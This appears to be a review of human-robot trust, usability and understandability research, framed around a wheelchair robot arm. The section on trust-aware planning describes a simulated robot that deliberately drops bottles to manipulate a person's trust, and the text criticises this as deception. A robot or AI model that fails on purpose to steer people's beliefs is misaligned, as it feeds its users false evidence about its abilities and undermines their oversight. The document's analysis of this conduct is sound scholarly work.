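She gives up useful help when the cups are evenly mixed, and accepts spills from nearly half the beakers when most of the cups are rigid. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call *functional specificity*, the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between a machine's functions and modes. They use *resolution* to mean how finely trust tracks differences in ability. If she trusts the arm at seven out of ten with mugs and six out of ten with beakers, she has noticed the difference, but her trust has poor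 resolution.

Experience alone corrects these errors slowly. An arm that succeeds exactly 80% of the time has about a 38% chance of managing nine or more fetches out of ten, so she can't tell from ten fetches whether an arm is above the threshold. About one user in six will see the arm succeed with her first three soft cups, and she would naturally but wrongly conclude that it handles them reliably. The manufacturer can test the arm hundreds of times with each kind of cup, so it is in a much better position to tell her how often the arm succeeds.

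An override lowers the threshold for relying on the arm. Suppose she notices half of the arm's failures in time to stop it, and then fetches the drink by hand, a loss of 2. Her average loss from a failure falls from 10 to 6, and the threshold falls from 80% to about 67%. This is a good reason to rely more on an arm she can stop, even though its grasp hasn't improved. It holds only if she does catch the failures, and the calculation leaves out the effort of watching.

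### Measuring trust

Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire after people have used the robot. Chen and colleagues used four questions by Muir, an early researcher on trust in machines, and averaged the answers into a single score from 1 to 7. The questions cover how predictable the robot's behaviour is, how far the person can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations, and how much they trust it overall. Mayer and colleagues, however, distinguish predictability from trust, and a robot that dropped every glass could get the highest score for predictability.

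Other questionnaires divide trust up differently. Jian and colleagues' 2000 scale mixes statements of confidence in a system with statements of suspicion. On Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale, respondents give percentages, such as how much of the time the robot was reliable, which can at least be compared with its actual reliability. Ullman and Malle's Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) separates trust in a robot's performance from moral trust, which covers qualities such as sincerity. Trust in performance matters most for a wheelchair arm, but moral trust could matter too if the arm's camera sends pictures of the user's kitchen to the manufacturer.

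A questionnaire given after the session can't show when trust rose or fell. If the arm spilled the second drink and then carried eight without trouble, a middling score might mean that the user was alarmed and then regained her trust, or that she trusted the arm moderately throughout. An overall score also doesn't show whether she trusted the arm differently with mugs and beakers, unless the questionnaire covers each separately.

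Researchers can continuously record behaviour such as how often people intervene, how long they wait before intervening, or whether they take advice. But people may rarely intervene because they trust the system, are tired or have no better option, and the count doesn't show which reason applies.

Physical signals might reveal a person's trust in a robot before the person acts on that trust. Some researchers have tried to detect it from brain activity and facial expressions. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, used movement. In their experiment, a robot arm helped a person mix chemicals. The team varied how long the arm took, how far it kept from the person's body and how high it rose near the head. After each new movement, the person compared it with the best one so far and chose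 the one that inspired more trust.

Meanwhile, motion sensors recorded how much people faced the gripper and the task, how far their heads moved from the starting position, how closely their hand speed matched the robot's, and how quickly they reacted. The team added the smoothness and curvature of the robot's path. A trained model used the differences between two movements to predict which one the person preferred, with 84% accuracy. Its area under the curve was 0.90, which means that, given one example of each answer, the model ranks them correctly 90% of the time.

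This is promising for a factory that wants its robot to move in a way each worker likes, but the accuracy overstates how well the model measures trust. The model predicts which of two movements a person prefers, and somebody could prefer the slower one without trusting the robot with acid at either speed. Because the inputs include the robot's own motion, the model could also do fairly well by learning that people like smooth paths, without learning much from the person. The human signals are ambiguous, too. Campagna and colleagues note that some studies link moving around more to discomfort, while others find that people who lack confidence in a robot freeze. A wheelchair user who can barely turn her head would look frozen whether or not she trusted the robot.

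In their slot-machine experiment, Xiao and colleagues modelled trust as something people learn from rewards. Their model keeps one value for following the AI's advice and another for ignoring it, both starting at zero. Each payout changes the value of what the participant has been doing, and the difference between the two values determines the predicted probability of following the advice next time. The model tracked two participants' ratings well, explaining 64% and 62% of the variation. Of the other two, one followed the advice almost every time, which left little variation to explain, and the other's trust rose and fell in ways that two values couldn't capture.

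The design also limits what the experiment could show about calibration. The AI recommended the machine with the highest expected reward, so following its advice was the best choice on average and a participant could hardly trust it too much. Since every play gave at least 1 point, the formula as printed raises the value of whatever the participant keeps doing, even if another machine would have given far more. The formula is useful for modelling how a habit of following advice forms, but a person can also form that habit with a bad adviser.

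### Too much trust, and trust that performance doesn't explain

The best-known experiment on over-trust in robots is a 2016 evacuation study by Robinette and colleagues. A robot led participants to a meeting room, guiding some of them badly on the way. Smoke then appeared and a fire alarm went off. People followed the robot, including those who had just seen it make mistakes, although they could have left the way they came in.

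It is hard to say how much of this was trust. The participants had little time, and following a machine presented as an emergency guide may have seemed the obvious thing to do. The experiment clearly shows that they followed the robot even though its record didn't justify doing so. That is worrying for safety, because a robot that leads people towards a fire harms them whatever their attitude to it. But changing the behaviour would require knowing whether the participants overrated the robot or simply didn't stop to think.

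In a 2011 meta-analysis, Hancock and colleagues distinguished a robot's performance, such as its reliability and failure rate, from attributes such as its personality and how human it looks. Performance was more strongly associated with trust, which is reassuring. Attributes make trust harder to calibrate, because a manufacturer can give the wheelchair arm a friendly voice without making it any better at holding cups.

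A small study, *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* (Heron and Lau, 2026), suggests how much a robot's manner may matter. People solved a mystery with a small talking robot, with no experimenter in the room and nobody secretly controlling the robot. In one task, the robot held the information they needed and could answer only yes or no. In the other task, they could work with or without its help. One version of the robot gave plain answers, while the other also offered help unprompted and encouraged people when it detected signs of frustration.

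Among the 24 people whose sessions worked properly, trust on one questionnaire averaged 67 out of 100 with the responsive robot and 39 with the plain one. On Schaefer's scale, the averages were 77 and 59. Yet the two groups solved the tasks about equally well, with accuracies of 66% and 60%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The responsive robot may have earned the extra trust, rather than gaining it through encouragement alone. When Heron and Lau coded the conversations, they found helpful guidance in 84% of its exchanges and 68% of the plain robot's, so it may have been the better partner even if this didn't show in the scores. However, the size of its advantage on the questionnaires depends on excluding five of the 29 sessions, in which speech recognition had largely failed. With those sessions included, the estimated advantage fell to about 7 points on each questionnaire,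 and the range of plausible values included zero. Assignment to the two robots also wasn't fully random, because replacements for people who didn't turn up took the next free slot. Heron and Lau call the study a pilot and present the results as exploratory.

### After the arm makes a mistake

Trust usually falls when a robot fails, and the size of the fall depends on what came before. Chen and colleagues asked people to watch videos of a robot clearing a table and to rate their trust after each object. Successes raised trust gradually and failures lowered it, with the largest falls among people who had trusted the robot most. In previous experiments by Desai and colleagues, early failures led to much lower trust than later ones. Someone may therefore stop using a wheelchair-mounted robot arm if it spills something on the first morning, but tolerate the same spill a month later.

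Robots can try to regain trust by apologising, explaining what went wrong, promising to do better or denying that they were at fault. Esterwood and Robert tested these four strategies with a robot that made repeated errors. None fully restored people's view of how trustworthy the robot was.

This may not be bad for calibration. If the arm drops 45% of soft cups and its user stops letting it carry them, her trust has become more accurate, and an apology that restored her trust would lead to more spills. Repair makes sense when trust has fallen too far, as when one dropped beaker puts her off using the arm for mugs. She then needs specific information, for example that the arm has trouble with thin plastic but not with china. After a software update that fixes the grip on soft cups, she needs evidence of the fix, ideally a few attempts with an empty beaker.

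While it works, a machine can also look for signs that people trust it too much or too little. Xiao and colleagues describe a system by Okamura and Yamada that monitors how much people rely on it and gives them an alert or explanation when their trust appears poorly calibrated. Such a system needs a good estimate of how well it does the task at hand. A robot arm whose training included no collapsible cups may lack that estimate for them and so give no warning.

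### A robot that plans around a person's trust

Chen and colleagues go further and make trust part of the robot's planning. Their method, the trust-POMDP, uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can detect which objects are still on the table but not how much its partner trusts it, so it keeps a probability for each level of trust from 1 to 7 and updates them according to what happens.

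The task is to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reaches for an object, the person either lets it continue or steps in and moves the object herself. The team earns points as follows:

| | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The calculation for the cups also applies here. It always makes sense to let the robot try to move the bottle. Letting it try the can makes sense if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time, and letting it try the glass makes sense if it succeeds more than three-quarters of the time.

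To plan, the robot needs to predict how trust changes and how it affects what people do. For the changes, the model assumes that the next level of trust is a straight-line function of the present one plus some random variation, with a different line for each event, such as a success with a bottle or a failure with the glass. For the behaviour, it assumes that trust θ determines b, the person's estimate of the chance that the robot will succeed, and that b determines the probability P that she lets it continue:

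b = S(kθ + m)

P = S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, and k and m are values that the researchers fitted for each kind of object. In the model, trust makes the most difference where failure loses the most points. If a person thinks the robot has a 50% chance of succeeding with the glass, the expected score is −3 points and the model predicts that she lets it continue only about 5% of the time. If she thinks it has a 90% chance, the prediction rises to about 86%. For a bottle, the same change raises the prediction only from 62% to 71%.

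The researchers fitted the model to data from 222 online participants. It predicted their choices slightly better than a model without trust, but it also had more adjustable parameters, so the better fit alone is weak evidence that trust drove their choices.

They then compared two robots. One planned with the trust model and took the bottles first and the glass last. The other planned without it and took the glass, the most valuable object, first. In an online experiment with 201 people, those with the trust-planning robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. With a real robot and 20 participants, nobody in the trust-planning group stepped in for the can, and the group stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-planning robot scored significantly more points in both experiments.

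This is good evidence that the order of the objects matters. It is less clear that trust explains the effect, because average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that, in the other group, early successes with the glass and the can raised trust enough to make up for the extra interventions. Both robots succeeded at everything they tried. More reliance on a perfect robot is always better, so these experiments could show a benefit from raising trust but not from lowering it.

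The team used a simulation to study a robot that needs less trust. They gave it a 90% chance of dropping the glass, allowed it to fail on purpose with any object, and cut the points for a bottle to 0.3 so that dropping one had little effect on the score. The best plan began with the can, to test the simulated person's trust. If the person let the robot take it, the robot inferred that trust was high and deliberately dropped the bottles before reaching for the glass, by which time the person was likely to step in. If the person stepped in at the can, the robot skipped the deliberate failures. This plan scored −1.36 points on average, against −1.65 for a plan that aimed at the highest possible trust. The difference is small, but it shows that maximising trust can work against the task. The experiment involved no real people, who might respond to the failures by stepping in at the right moment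 or by switching the robot off.

### Is steering trust manipulation?

A robot that drops bottles on purpose to change someone's mind and behaviour is deceiving her, because she thinks the failures show what it can do. In *Trust in Robots*, a collection of research from the Vienna University of Technology, Koeszegi and Vincze (2022) ask whether it is ethical to design devices that trigger trust at all, and whether robots should simulate trustworthy behaviour. The concern is sharper for staged failures, which depend on Chen and colleagues' assumption that people don't expect the robot to deceive them deliberately.

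A designer can reply that influence is unavoidable, because any order in which a robot clears the table affects trust, even if the robot ignores trust when choosing the order. On this view, the aim of the influence is what matters. Steering trust can bring it into line with what the robot can do, and a person who rightly takes over the wine glass is better off than one who watches it break.

The reply works well for starting with the bottles, because the robot really can move them. The person gets true evidence of what it can do, and the method would still work if she knew the reason for the order. A new wheelchair arm could likewise start with cold water in a sturdy mug, and the manual could explain why.

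It works badly for the staged failures, which give the person false evidence about the bottles to correct her view of the glass. Because the model has only one level of trust for the whole robot, the robot cannot make this correction without making her view of everything else less accurate, much as a single success rate misleads the wheelchair user about her cups. If she learned that the failures were staged, she would also have reason to doubt every later failure, including the real ones.

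The method itself does not aim at calibration either. The robot maximises points, and trust ends up closer to its ability only because the points reflect what the team wants. If a manufacturer awarded points for hours of use instead, the same method would raise trust in an arm that spills. Xiao and colleagues suggest that future systems should estimate a person's trust and act more independently when it is high, to prevent both too much and too little reliance. This carries a milder version of the same risk, because a user who trusts the arm too much would get an arm that does more on its own just when she is least likely to be watching. How independently the arm acts should depend on how well it handles the cup it is holding.

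Chen and colleagues staged the failures because their robot couldn't talk. A simpler and more honest solution for the wheelchair arm would be a small light that turns amber when the arm reaches for a soft cup.

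## Usability, workload and the feeling of control

A user may know exactly which cups her wheelchair-mounted robot arm can handle and still find the arm tiring or irritating to use. Experiments with assistive arms only partly support designers' common expectation that people will like help that saves them time and effort, because people tend to feel less in control as the robot does more.

### What usability means

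The standard ISO 9241-11 defines usability as how far specified users can achieve specified goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use. Effectiveness is how completely and accurately they achieve those goals, efficiency is how much time and effort this takes, and satisfaction is how well the experience meets their needs and expectations.

Effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction can move in different directions. Suppose the user fetches ten mugs by steering every movement of the arm herself. All ten arrive without spilling, but each takes ten minutes. With the policy's help, each takes one minute, but two of the ten spill. Effectiveness has fallen from 100% to 80%, while efficiency has risen from 6 unspilled mugs an hour to 48. Whether the arm has become more usable depends on how much she minds a spill.

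The context affects which interface works best as much as the user does. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, had a robot arm feed fruit to ten people with impaired mobility, who instructed it by voice or on a tablet. When they ate alone, they rated the voice interface higher on nearly every question. When they ate and chatted with a caregiver, most of the ratings favoured the tablet, and one participant complained that the voice interface interrupted the conversation. Testing people only while they ate alone would therefore have led to the wrong choice of interface for shared meals.

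### Scoring usability, workload and teamwork

The most common questionnaire is the System Usability Scale, which John Brooke devised for office computer systems. People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable, such as finding the system easy to use, and the even-numbered ones are unfavourable, such as finding it cumbersome. The score runs from 0 to 100:

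Score = 2.5 × [(sum of odd answers − 5) + (25 − sum of even answers)]

If the wheelchair user answers 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 to the odd statements and 2, 1, 2, 3 and 2 to the even ones, the sums are 20 and 10 and the score is 2.5 × (15 + 15) = 75. The score is useful mainly for comparison and isn't a percentage. The average across many products is about 68. None of the statements concerns physical safety or who controls the movement, so an arm could score 75 while regularly coming too close to her face.

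Workload has its own questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate six things from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning a heavier load. Many researchers simply average the six. In the full version, people also go through all 15 pairs of scales and choose which of the two contributed more to their workload, and each scale's weight is the number of times they chose it. Here are some invented ratings for the wheelchair arm:

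| Scale | Steering by hand | With the policy's help | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 50 | 3 |
| Physical demand | 80 | 20 | 1 |
| Time pressure | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Poor performance | 10 | 40 | 4 |
| Effort | 80 | 30 | 2 |
| Frustration | 40 | 70 | 5 |
| **Simple average** | **50** | **40** | |
| **Weighted average** | **44** | **49** | |

The help lowers her workload by the simple average but raises it by the weighted average, because frustration and failure bother her more than physical effort does. A team that publishes only one average would hide the most useful finding, which is that the help reduces her physical effort but frustrates her.

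Neither questionnaire measures how well two partners coordinate. Many researchers measure this with Guy Hoffman's fluency metrics, which they can calculate from a video. Human and robot idle time are the shares of the task during which each does nothing. Concurrent activity is the share during which both are active. Functional delay is the share of the task that passes between one partner finishing an action and the other starting the next, and it can be negative if the actions overlap.

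Suppose a drink takes 60 seconds. The user and the arm steer together for 15 seconds, then the arm carries the mug alone for 30. It stops near her mouth, she hesitates for 6 seconds, and she drinks for 9. She is idle for 36 seconds (60%) and the arm for 15 (25%). Concurrent activity, the time they steer together, is also 25%, and functional delay, her hesitation, is 10%. A factory would want to cut that much idle time, since an idle worker costs money, but a user with a tired hand may be glad of the rest. The 6-second hesitation is more likely to be a problem, because it may mean she can't tell whether the arm has finished moving.

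### Feeling in control and being in control

The *sense of agency* is the feeling of causing an outcome. According to *Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021), a review that draws on neuroscience, this feeling arises when the brain compares the sensations a person expects from a movement with those that follow. When they match, she experiences the movement as her own. The sense of agency is weak when they don't match, for example when someone else lifts her arm unexpectedly, or when she tries to lift it but an anaesthetic prevents the movement she predicted.

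A person's actual authority over a robot is what their commands can change. Schoeller and colleagues discuss a related quantity, empowerment, which measures how much influence a person could have over what they sense next, whether or not they use it.

A robot can make its user feel in control without giving her control. Suppose the wheelchair arm has learned that its user drinks from the blue mug every morning, and it sets off for the mug as soon as she touches the joystick, whichever way she pushes. Since she pushes towards the mug anyway, the arm moves as she expects, and she feels that she is steering it. She will notice that she isn't only when she wants a glass and the arm still goes to the mug. Schoeller and colleagues also note that external cues can induce a feeling of agency, so a light that blinks with every push might strengthen her impression without giving her any more control.

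Conversely, a user can have a great deal of authority over a robot arm and still feel as if somebody else is driving it. Suppose she picks a mug on a screen, and the arm stops or switches to a different mug as soon as she tells it to. But on its way, it swings out to the side and turns its wrist in a way she would never have chosen.

A questionnaire item such as "I felt in control" measures only the feeling of control, so measuring a user's actual authority over the robot requires an override test, such as the one in which the arm reaches for the wrong cup.

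### Less effort without more satisfaction

The clearest case in which performance and satisfaction diverge involves the intended users of these arms. In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012) trained ten people with spinal cord injuries to use a robot arm for one or two hours a week over three weeks. They randomly assigned each person to manual or automatic mode. In manual mode, the user directly commanded the gripper's position and angle. In automatic mode, the user clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm fetched it. The six household objects were on two shelves, one at countertop height and the other near the floor.

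After three weeks, the manual and automatic groups took about the same time, but the automatic group put in significantly less effort. The manual group had improved a lot with practice, so a single-afternoon test would have made automation look better than it did by the end. *Clinical Activities*, from the Assistive Robotics Lab at UCF, reports that the groups' times were similar for the countertop shelf, but the automatic group was still faster with the low shelf, where the gripper blocked the manual users' view.

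An earlier paper on the experiment, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues' *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, reports satisfaction scores from a questionnaire about how a device affects the user's competence, adaptability and self-esteem. On a scale from −3 to +3, the automatic group averaged 2.00 and the manual group 2.19.

This is weak evidence that people prefer manual control. The study had only ten participants, the paper reports no significance test for the difference, and each score is for one mode, not a comparison of the two. Both groups' scores were also so high that there was little room for a large difference. But Kim and colleagues had expected the easier mode to be more satisfying, and they found no sign of that. In interviews, participants saw the benefits of the robot's autonomy, while those who had used manual mode said they liked being in charge.

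Kim and colleagues also found that satisfaction depended strongly on performance in automatic mode. Its correlation with the number of clicks was −0.90 in the automatic group, compared with −0.30 in the manual group. They conclude that people tolerate their own poor performance better than a machine's. That is plausible, but in groups this small, one or two unhappy people could produce the difference in correlation.

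### When the help comes at the right moment

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani et al., 2017) compared two kinds of shared autonomy. In the first, which the paper calls blending, the robot helps only once it is fairly confident which object the user wants. In the second, the robot helps from the start. While several objects are still possible, it moves the gripper closer to all of them, giving more weight to the more likely ones.

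Ten people with experience in robotics used both blending and constant help to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With constant help they were significantly faster and moved the joysticks less, and they noticed that they were faster, but they felt significantly less in control. On a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer constant help), the average was 2.9, which leans towards blending but was not statistically significant. One participant disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

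The recorded movements help explain why participants disagreed. Some who preferred constant help had changed their technique, letting the robot do most of the work and nudging it towards the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot, which suggests that it was approaching the object in a way they wouldn't have chosen. Yet one participant who pushed against the robot finished sooner with constant help than with blending, so completion time alone would not have revealed the problem.

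A second experiment used a harder task, in which 23 able-bodied people positioned a fork above one of three bites of food using a two-way joystick that they had to switch between modes. Each person tried direct control, blending, constant help and full autonomy. People felt less in control with every step towards autonomy, and full autonomy was the fastest. Unlike in the first experiment, they ranked constant help significantly above blending. They also succeeded more often with constant help than with either blending or direct control.

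Blending failed here because the help came too late. The hardest part was turning the fork to point downwards at the start, before the robot could predict which bite the user wanted. The robot lacked confidence in its prediction 69% of the time, so people did most of the difficult work themselves and got help once the task was easy. With constant help, the robot turned the fork straight away, since all three bites required the same turn, and eight of the 22 people in the analysis never had to switch modes. People seem willing to give up some control when the help removes the part they find hard.

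Javdani and colleagues' participants ranked direct control above full autonomy on average, although it was slower and took far more effort, but the difference was not significant. The ranking is also weak evidence of how much people value steering, because in full autonomy the robot chose which bite to take. One participant called full autonomy the fastest and easiest method but complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted. Testing whether people mind giving up control of the movement would have required a fifth method in which the user chose the bite and the robot did everything else, as in Kim and colleagues' automatic mode.

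The loss of control in the feeding experiment was partly real. When the camera's estimate of the food's position was slightly off, the robot's constant help kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the user tried to correct it. Some users overcame this, but the method wasn't designed to let them. So a low rating for "I felt in control" can accurately describe a robot that works against its user's corrections, and a friendlier interface may not fix that.

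Sharing control also changed whom people blamed. Of the eight participants who missed a bite under full autonomy, five commented on the algorithm's failure. Under direct control, 19 people missed at least once, but only two commented on their own performance. Others blamed the joystick, the viewing angle or the system in general. With the two shared methods, people did not blame the algorithm even for errors it caused. This could make shared autonomy more pleasant to use, but it could also stop users from reporting faults the manufacturer needs to know about.

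### Preferences among people who need the help

Able-bodied volunteers can treat being fed slowly by a robot as a game. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead asked ten participants with impaired mobility, along with eight more who watched videos online, about different levels of autonomy. In the low-autonomy version, the user told the robot how to spear the fruit, at what angle to offer it and when to bring it to their mouth. Three other versions each automated one of these decisions. The team also staged errors, such as a failed attempt to pick up the fruit, from which the robot recovered on the next try.

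The study found no statistically significant differences between the levels of autonomy. Participants said that the low-autonomy version took more effort than the fully autonomous robot they had used before, but automating just one decision did not noticeably reduce the effort. The paper sums this up as "more autonomy is not always better", which is fair but does not prove that people prefer less autonomy. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate preference either way.

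Even the low-autonomy robot planned and carried out every movement itself. One participant owned a robot arm without this help and estimated that steering it to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth would take about 45 minutes. Trials in the study took a minute and a half on average. The study therefore compares ways of instructing a capable robot and does not provide evidence for direct control.

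The six participants with the most severe movement limitations gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy than the other four. They also found the robot more useful. This may be because each extra instruction takes more effort when a person has to give it by sipping and puffing on a tube. The paper suggests another explanation, that people who can do more for themselves expect more from a robot. An average over all ten participants would describe neither group well.

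Participants said that, in return for more autonomy, they would accept the robot failing to pick up the food about 30% of the time on average, and making errors in bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. These figures come from a supervised session in which the robot recovered from each error immediately. People might be less patient at home if the robot failed repeatedly during a meal.

### Which decisions people hand over

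People sometimes prefer to give up authority altogether. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), in *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, set up a mock factory in a laboratory, where a participant, a mobile robot and a human assistant fetched kits of parts and built a Lego model. In one version, the participant assigned all the tasks. In another, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the third, the robot assigned all the tasks.

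Participants preferred to let the robot allocate all the work, although the researchers had expected them to like the middle version best and the third least. The more authority participants had, the less fluent the team was and the less they wanted to work with the robot again. When they had a say, they tended to take on more than their share of the work. This was an experiment, though, and employees might feel differently about a robot that assigned their work every day for years.

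The result fits with the feeding studies if what matters is which decision the robot takes over. Allocating tasks against deadlines is difficult, and an algorithm does it well. People who gave it up still fetched and built with their own hands, so they kept their sense of agency over those movements. Choosing a marshmallow, by contrast, is easy, and the only right choice is the one the person wants. One of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' participants wanted to give a single command and control the speed himself, but have the robot decide everything else.

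None of these experiments tested this explanation directly. A team could do so with one arm and one task by separately varying who chooses the cup, who steers and who sets the speed. With the wheelchair arm, users would probably want to choose the drink themselves and gladly let the robot turn its wrist, but some may want to steer the last few centimetres to their mouth.

### Does an arm that adapts become easier to use?

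Xiao and colleagues argue that systems which adapt to their users improve usability, reduce workload and strengthen the sense of agency. They cite an experiment in which experts' success rates rose by about 5 to 8% when a decision aid included explanatory heatmaps, but this is evidence for explanations rather than adaptation. They also cite more relevant work on AI teammates that learned from users' input and reduced decision time and mental load, though it doesn't show that an adaptive robot arm would have the same effect.

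Javdani and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment in which 28 people tied ribbons round boxes while a robot stamped the same boxes. One version of the robot kept revising its guess about which box the person would go to next and changed course accordingly. The others either committed to a box after an initial guess or worked through the boxes in a fixed order. The team counted a collision whenever the robot's hand was within 8 centimetres of the person's, and the version that kept adapting spent significantly less time in collision.

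The opposing view is that adaptation makes a robot harder to predict. In Schoeller and colleagues' account, the sense of agency depends on predictions coming true, so adaptation should weaken that too. If the same push of the joystick moves the wheelchair arm differently from one day to the next, the user has to keep relearning what it does. Javdani and colleagues' grasping experiment offers some support, since one participant complained of unexpected movements when the robot helped constantly. But another disliked the constant help at first and came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved.

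That second comment suggests a way to reconcile the two views. Javdani and colleagues' robots adapted to what the person was doing at that moment, but by a fixed rule that engineers had written by hand, so people could get used to it. A learned policy that retrains on its user's habits changes the rule itself. It might come to match the user's way of reaching for a cup, which would reduce the struggle that some participants had with constant help. Or it might change just as the user had got used to the previous version. We can't tell which from the experiments described here, because none of them let a policy keep learning from its user for weeks.

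A trial could compare three kinds of help from a robotic arm for people with weak hands. All participants would use the same arm for two months. The arm's policy would never change for the first group, would adapt to the user for two weeks and then stay fixed for the second, and would keep adapting throughout for the third. Researchers would record time, spills, workload and how often users push against the arm. They would also regularly pause the arm in mid-reach and ask users where it is about to go.

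If adaptation helps because it fits the arm to the person, the second and third groups should do better than the first and work against the arm less. If continual change is confusing, the third group should predict the arm's next movement less accurately than the second, especially just after an update, and should report less control and more frustration. If both are true, the manufacturer would do best to let the arm learn during the first weeks and make later changes only when the user agrees.

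## Understanding what a robot is doing and why

Researchers can test whether a user understands a wheelchair-mounted robot arm by pausing it in mid-reach and asking her where it is about to go. Her answer is better evidence than any description of the arm, because understandability depends on the person. An arm that is easy to follow for someone who has used it for a year can baffle a new carer.

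A user who fully understands a robot arm can name its goal, predict its next movement and say what would have changed its behaviour. For example, she knows that it is reaching for the blue mug, will pass to the right of the teapot, and would have taken the glass if the mug had been out of reach. People often have only part of this knowledge. After a month of watching, she might predict nearly every movement without realising that the arm recognises her mug by its colour and could mistake another blue mug for it.

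### Words that people mix up

In *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Kong, Xing and colleagues (2024) compared 30 earlier surveys and found that researchers use the vocabulary around understandability inconsistently. Xiao and colleagues treat understandability and explainability as synonyms. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) separates transparency (disclosing information) from explainability (clarifying it). Kong and colleagues distinguish a model's explainability, the explanations people receive, and the interface that fits those explanations to a particular job.

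One workable set of meanings, applied to the wheelchair arm, is this:

| Term | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How far the process behind the behaviour is open to inspection | The manufacturer publishes the policy |
| Interpretability | How far a person can follow the model itself | An engineer can trace a short list of rules from camera reading to movement |
| Explainability | How well the system can clarify its behaviour | The arm reports that it avoided a cup because the cup looked soft |
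| Understandability | What a given person can correctly predict and explain | The user knows that the arm will avoid her plastic beaker, and why |

Transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to predict what a robot will do. Suppose a manufacturer publishes everything about its robot arm, including the training data, the code and hundreds of millions of network weights. The arm is transparent but hard to understand, because nobody can read those numbers and work out which cup it will pick up. A rival sells a sealed arm and discloses nothing, but within minutes everyone at the table can predict what it will do, because it always takes the nearest cup by the straightest route.

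However, users may not know why the arm chooses a particular cup. Perhaps the sealed arm's policy picks whichever cup looks largest to the camera, which is usually the nearest one. Users who believe it picks the nearest cup will be right until a large jug stands behind a small cup. Publishing a policy can also help users indirectly, because outside experts can run it through thousands of simulated kitchens and write down what they learn. Until somebody does that work, the user understands the arm no better than before.

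### Movements that reveal a goal

A robot can help people understand it by the way it moves. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) defined two properties of motion that can conflict. *Predictable* motion matches what an observer expects when she already knows the goal. *Legible* motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly and confidently. A longer treatment by Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compares this with handwriting. People write predictably in a diary, in their usual scrawl, and legibly when somebody else has to read their writing.

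The mathematics starts from the assumption that people expect a robot to move efficiently. A cost function C gives each path ξ a number, which is lower for more efficient paths. One common choice is

C[ξ] = ½ ∫ |ξ′(t)|² dt

where ξ′(t) is the velocity at time t. For a movement of fixed duration, this penalises long paths and bursts of speed. The most predictable path from the start S to a goal G is the one with the lowest cost.

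For legible motion, the robot needs a model of how an observer guesses the goal from the first part of a movement. Dragan and Srinivasa use Bayes' rule. For each possible goal, they ask how probable the movement so far would be if that were the real goal, and they assume that a path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises. When the robot has moved from S to a point Q, the probability of goal G is approximately

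P(G | S→Q) = (1/Z) × [exp(−C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] × P(G)

Here C[S→Q] is the cost of the path so far, V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to the goal, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost of the whole trip. P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The fraction measures how much of a detour the robot has made if G is its goal, and a bigger detour makes G less likely.

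The legibility score of a path is the average probability that the observer gives to the real goal, G_R, while she watches:

Legibility = ∫ P(G_R | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger at the beginning, when the observer most needs the information. Near the end, any movement makes the goal obvious.

Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart, and the gripper starts 40 centimetres in front of the point midway between them. It is going for the right-hand cup. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the cost be the length of the path in centimetres divided by 5. Both cups are equally far from the start and equally likely, so most of the terms cancel. What remains depends only on the distances from the gripper to the two cups:

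P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(distance to left cup − distance to right cup)/5))

On the straight path, the gripper is 5 centimetres right of the centre line after moving 20 centimetres forwards. It is 20.6 centimetres from the right cup and 25 from the left, so the probability that the right cup is its target is 71%. On a path that bows outwards, the gripper is 8 centimetres right of the centre line after moving 10 centimetres forwards, and 12 centimetres right of it after 20 and after 30.

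| Distance moved forwards | P(right), straight path | P(right), bowed path |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 58% | 73% |
| 20 cm | 71% | 87% |
| 30 cm | 88% | 94% |

If these three moments have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the straight path scores 0.67 for legibility and the bowed path 0.81. The bowed path is a little less predictable, because it is about 2.5 centimetres longer and an observer who already knew the goal would consider it only about 60% as probable as the straight one.

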